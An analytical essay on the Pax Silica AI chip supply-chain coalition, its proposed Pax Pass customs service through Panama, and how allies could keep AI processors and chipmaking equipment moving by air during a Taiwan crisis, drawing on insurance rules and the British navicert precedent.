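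Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced nine more parties at a summit on June 25, 2026: the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The State Department's own list had ten new signatories, MLex reported the next day (*US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). *From Blacklist Screening to Proof of Origin* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese software company's summary of the department's fact sheet, lists El Salvador as the tenth and gives a total of 24. ITIF counted 25 by August.

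The Pax Silica declaration places no firm obligation on its members. In the text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, members "encourage" joint projects, "believe in" private investment and "understand the importance of" coordinating how they protect sensitive technology. Their strongest commitment is an intention to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against other countries' unfair trade practices. The declaration mentions logistics only once, in a list of industries. It contains no budget, deadline or penalty, and no rule for sharing scarce chips if someone attacks a member. The binding rules are in each country's own export controls and defense supply laws.

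Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. It endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States on January 27, 2026, and the Stimson Center notes that American officials have hinted it may sign later. Focus Taiwan (2026) calls it a "non-signatory participant". This arrangement presumably spares other members a dispute with China, but it leaves Taiwan without a comparable statement with Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

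The gap widened in November, when ten governments signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on technology security and resilience. These groups would be the natural place to write a crisis plan. But the signatories listed in Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) don't include Taiwan, the Netherlands or Germany, which host TSMC, ASML and Zeiss.

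### Pax Pass

At the June summit Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a service for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that it would start "soon". The plan is in a funding notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), which calls the resulting trade corridor a "Silicon Highway". A shipment would go through these steps:

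1. The shipper's customs and cargo filings go into a shared system, along with optional documents such as invoices.
2. Software looks for anomalies and gives customs officers a risk score.
3. An early inspection adds x-ray images and photographs. If the papers list 100 servers and the x-ray shows a crate too light to hold them, the system flags it.
4. Shippers whose goods pass can join a registry of trusted companies, and customs authorities send their cargo through a "Fast Lane".
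5. A cryptographically signed log records each handover from the freight facility to the destination port.

The service has probably not started. The U.S. Department of State planned to begin on September 30, 2026, but by November 17 Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or begun work, though it noted that a failed search of public records doesn't prove there was no award. The department expected to choose further countries about 12 months into the project, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants, so expansion beyond Panama is unlikely before late 2027. The $50 million maximum has to cover both phases.

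Expansion is also limited to 21 listed economies. The list includes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan but not the Netherlands or Germany, although both signed the declaration. It also omits Malaysia, which buys a large share of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory and appears in several smuggling cases.

Panama is an odd place to test a system for AI chips, because chips flown from Taiwan to the United States cross the North Pacific. The test could still be useful for heavier goods. A container of American helium sailing from Texas to Asia could go through the canal, and saving a day in port would help because helium can't be stored for long. But success with one cooperative customs service would be weak evidence of how the system would work at an airport near a war.

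### The air routes

A single AI processor can depend on several flights before anyone switches it on:

| Route | Main cargo | Usual airports | Wartime weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands to Taiwan and South Korea | Lithography machines and spare parts | Amsterdam to Taoyuan or Incheon | The shortest routes cross Russia or China |
| South Korea to Taiwan | High-bandwidth memory | Incheon to Taoyuan | Both airports are close to a possible front |
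| Japan to Taiwan, South Korea and the US | Chemicals, wafers, chipmaking tools | Narita and Kansai, or by sea | Some chemicals need cooling and don't keep |
| US to Taiwan | Arizona wafers for packaging, machine parts | West Coast airports to Taoyuan | Pointless if the packaging plants stop |
| Taiwan to the US | Processors and servers | Taoyuan, often through Anchorage | Depends on Taiwan's airspace |

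Much of this cargo flies on Taiwan's China Airlines and EVA Air, on Korean Air, and on American carriers such as Atlas Air, FedEx and UPS. Before the pandemic, passenger planes carried about half of the world's air cargo in their holds. That space disappears as soon as passengers stop flying, so a crisis would cut cargo capacity well before any airport closed.

Anchorage is an easily overlooked chokepoint for chip shipments. Cargo planes stop there to refuel because they can carry more if they take off with less fuel. Flights from Europe might also need Anchorage in a war with China. Russia closed its airspace to European airlines in 2022, and many of their flights to East Asia now pass between Russia and Iran and then cross China. If war closed that route, a plane carrying ASML's machines would have to take a long southern route or fly over the Arctic and Alaska.

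The chips are light enough to move by air. Ten million AI processors a year, packed at 2 kilograms each, would weigh 20,000 tonnes, or about 385 tonnes a week. Four flights a week by large freighters could carry that, and Taoyuan airport handles more than two million tonnes of cargo a year. Finished racks are much heavier. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes and holds 72 processors, or 19 kilograms per processor, so shipping the same ten million in racks would take about 37 flights a week. In a crisis, Taiwan's companies should therefore fly out bare processors and leave server assembly to plants elsewhere.

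Chipmaking machines are hard to ship. A single EUV system fills about three Boeing 747 freighters. Spare parts are easier to move, and they would matter more in a war because a new machine takes months to install.

### Insurance and closed airspace

Losing insurance can ground planes long before they are in physical danger. Ordinary aviation policies exclude war, so airlines buy separate cover, which insurers can usually cancel on seven days' notice. Standard war policies also end automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, though a plane already in the air remains insured until it lands.

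The automatic clause applies worldwide. If American and Chinese forces began fighting near Taiwan, an airline could lose its war cover even for a flight from Amsterdam to Chicago. Leasing companies generally require this cover, so many planes would be grounded until governments replaced it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers gave notice that they would withdraw most of their war liability cover, and the United States and European governments provided replacement cover within days. A Chinese quarantine would not trigger the clause unless the great powers began shooting at each other, but insurers could still exclude Taiwan or raise their prices.

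The cargo needs its own insurance policy. A freighter with 100 tonnes of bare processors would carry 50,000 of them, worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, several times the value of the plane. Few insurers would accept that much on one flight, so shippers would have to spread the processors over many. Standard war cover for air cargo applies mainly while the goods are on the aircraft, so chips waiting in a warehouse at Taoyuan would be uninsured against a missile strike.

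The insurance would be affordable, however. At 1 percent of the cargo's value, insuring a full load would cost $15 million, or $300 per processor. Even at 5 percent it would be $1,500 per processor, which buyers short of chips would gladly pay. Governments would have to ensure that insurance was available at all, and that crews were willing to fly. A bonus could persuade some pilots, but it wouldn't help if the airspace was closed to everyone.

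Airlines react quickly to danger around Taiwan. When China held live-fire exercises in August 2022, Korean Air and Asiana cancelled flights to the island, and other airlines took longer routes. A closure of Taiwan's airspace could last much longer. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights on the first day of Russia's invasion and had not reopened them three years later. Ukrainian exporters could use trucks and trains through Poland, but Taiwan's would depend on ships returning from supply runs to the island. A 20-foot container could hold about 10,000 packed processors, so even one ship a week would have ample room.

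South Korea would be better off. Its land border is closed, so almost all its trade moves by sea or air, but Busan is only about 200 kilometers from the Japanese port of Fukuoka. If Incheon airport became too dangerous, memory makers could send their chips to Japan by ferry and fly them out from there. Most of that memory would still have to reach a packaging plant in Taiwan.

### Theft and tampering

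Criminals already know how to exploit cargo terminals. In April 2023, thieves collected about 400 kilograms of gold from an Air Canada warehouse in Toronto by presenting a forged copy of a shipping document. A wartime rush would make such frauds easier, because terminals would handle unfamiliar drivers, diverted flights and last-minute changes of plan.

Tampering would be harder but could do more harm. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in the mail, installed spying devices and sent it on. In 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in pagers that Hezbollah had bought. An enemy could hardly alter a finished processor in transit, but it could change a server's circuit boards, power supplies or software in a warehouse.

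Familiar defenses include numbered seals, which reveal an opened crate, although a skilled thief may copy them. Trackers can report a pallet's location, shocks and temperature changes, but jamming of satellite navigation is common near war zones. On arrival, the buyer can verify each processor's identity using its built-in key and compare the server's software with the manufacturer's version. These checks cost little compared with a $30,000 chip. They would be most useful for machines going to armed forces or intelligence agencies, where a single altered server could do more damage than the loss of a whole shipment.

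### What allies could prepare

The possible measures deal with different dangers, and some are much closer to ready than others:

| Measure | What it would solve | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative hubs | Danger or crowding at one airport | Airports exist; handling plans may not | Can't replace Taiwan's own airports |
| Military airlift | Lack of insurance or willing airlines | Planes exist | Troops and ammunition come first |
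| Fighter escorts | Interception by aircraft | Possible, with a high risk of escalation | Little help against missiles |
| Sealed and tracked cargo | Theft, tampering, lost shipments | Available now | Doesn't keep a route open |
| Shared customs data | Delays and diversion | Partly in place | Members differ in their laws and trust |

Japan has the best **alternative hubs**. The airline ANA once ran a cargo hub at Naha in Okinawa, which is close to Taiwan but also to American bases that China might attack. Kansai is safer and better equipped. The Philippines is another candidate, because Pax Silica's first infrastructure project is a 16.2-square-kilometer industrial zone in New Clark City, near a large airport. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes the project mainly as a way to build a supply chain free of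 Chinese influence, but its location could also make it useful for moving goods in a crisis. On Taiwan itself, Hualien's airport lies behind mountains on the east coast, while Taoyuan's faces the strait. But trucks from the fabs would have to reach Hualien by roads that earthquakes and landslides often block.

**Military airlift** would need few planes. Ten C-17 flights a week, each carrying 40 tonnes, could move ten million bare processors a year. The US government can also call on commercial freighters through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise planes for emergencies in return for peacetime business. It used the program during both wars with Iraq and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The air force would want the same freighters for ammunition, though chips could travel on the return flights.

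**Escorts** are the least promising option. Fighters could discourage Chinese pilots from forcing a cargo plane to turn around, but China's long-range air defense missiles can reach across the Taiwan Strait. An escort would also invite a clash that could end the airlift. An agreement to leave relief flights alone would protect the planes better.

**Shared customs data** would be the easiest to expand. Since 2018 the United States has required airlines to send shipment details before they load cargo onto a US-bound plane. It also has agreements with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union to recognize one another's vetted traders. Pax Pass would partly duplicate these measures, but it would add inspection images and a record of who held the cargo. Allies could extend the existing agreements to flights that don't stop in the United States, such as those carrying Korean memory chips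 to Taiwan.

The best first purchase would be an automatic insurance guarantee and contracts for a few freighters. Together these would remove the most likely early causes of a halt in shipments. A government would pay for the guarantee mainly when planes or cargo were lost.

### The navicert precedent

A certificate that speeds up trusted cargo can become a way to control cargo without one, as Britain showed in both world wars. While blockading Germany, the Royal Navy stopped neutral ships and took them to British ports for searches that could last for weeks. In 1916 Britain began offering American exporters a certificate called the navicert, with which cargo could usually pass the patrols without a long delay. Exporters applied before loading, and British officials checked the goods, the buyer and the quantity that the receiving country normally imported before approving the shipment.

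Some neutral countries made their own arrangements. Dutch businessmen set up the Netherlands Overseas Trust in 1914, which received imports on behalf of Dutch companies and guaranteed that the goods would not go on to Germany. The trust did much the same job as the registry of trusted companies planned for Pax Pass.

Britain revived the navicert in December 1939, at first as a voluntary service. After Germany conquered France and gained most of Europe's western coast, the British navy had too much water to patrol. From the summer of 1940, Britain presumed that cargo without a navicert was bound for the enemy and could seize it. A second document, the ship warrant, put pressure on shipowners, who could lose access to British fuel, repairs and insurance around the world if they refused to cooperate. Air cargo had similar certificates, called aircerts.

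Pax Pass could develop along the same lines. In peacetime, a company without a pass would only wait longer. In a war, allied customs services could hold all uncertified AI chips, and governments could deny fuel, spare parts and insurance to airlines that carried them. Governments would seldom need to intercept a plane, because cargo aircraft depend on Western manufacturers and a few large airports. Export licenses already give Washington more control at the source than Britain had over American cotton or copper. The pass would add control over what happened to the chips after they left the factory.

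Britain lost goodwill by using this power. American exporters liked navicerts because they saved time, but many people resented asking a foreign government for permission to trade with another neutral country. In July 1916, Britain also blacklisted more than 80 American companies suspected of helping its enemies. President Wilson wrote privately that his patience was almost at an end, and Congress gave him powers to retaliate. The United States still joined the war on Britain's side in April 1917, but by then German submarine attacks had angered Americans far more than the dispute with Britain had.

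The neutral countries most important to AI chips today would include Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, which assemble or test electronics and trade heavily with China. Some might accept slower trade rather than use a pass that required them to report every buyer. Pressure to choose sides has apparently begun. Hamamoto describes press reports of an internal State Department draft that would have told signatories of a separate US-led statement on AI that they could not also join a Chinese-led group and remain trusted partners. Kazakhstan belongs to both camps. The draft is not official policy, but it shows how easily access to a customs service could come to depend on political loyalty.

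Allies could reduce the damage by publishing the criteria, giving refused shippers a quick appeal, and promising not to use the data for commercial advantage. These questions are still open in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) asks who would control the information and what would happen if the AI made a mistake. The contractor might also run a shipping business. The department requires applicants to disclose such conflicts but has left the remedies to be set in the final award. In wartime, an honest company wrongly rated high-risk could lose its customers before anyone corrected the error.

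### Money, enforcement and a crisis plan

The Chinese government objects mainly to the coalition's existence. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, calls the coalition an "exclusive small circle" that politicizes the supply chain. Western critics worry more that it will achieve too little. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists their complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Mexico's absence matters because Taiwanese companies assemble many AI servers there.

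Pax Silica's funding is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million, about the price of one new gas tanker, into a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, though it isn't clear that the request will become law.

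Bean nonetheless considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. Defenders can point out that a binding treaty would have taken years to negotiate and attracted fewer members. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, despite their hostility, had signed the same document for the first time. Private investment could make the government's contribution less important. Officials who already meet regularly will also find it easier to coordinate in an emergency.

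This is a good defense of the coalition as a forum for investment, but a weaker defense of its role in wartime. Qatar had been a member for only about two months when Iranian attacks stopped its helium production. Helberg described the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a learning moment while announcing a consortium of investors. Chipmakers found other helium on the market, but if Taiwan's airspace closed, every member would want the same chips, and they could not rely on goodwill alone to settle who got them.

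The International Energy Agency offers a model for a firmer agreement. Its members, mostly rich oil importers, must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and its founding treaty set rules for sharing oil once supplies fell by 7 percent. They wrote those rules in 1974, after an oil embargo had already hurt them. Pax Silica could begin with a more modest agreement among the few governments that matter most to the route. The United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could agree on which airports to use, who would insure the flights and whose spare parts would fly first. Taiwan would have to take part, whether or not it ever signs the declaration.
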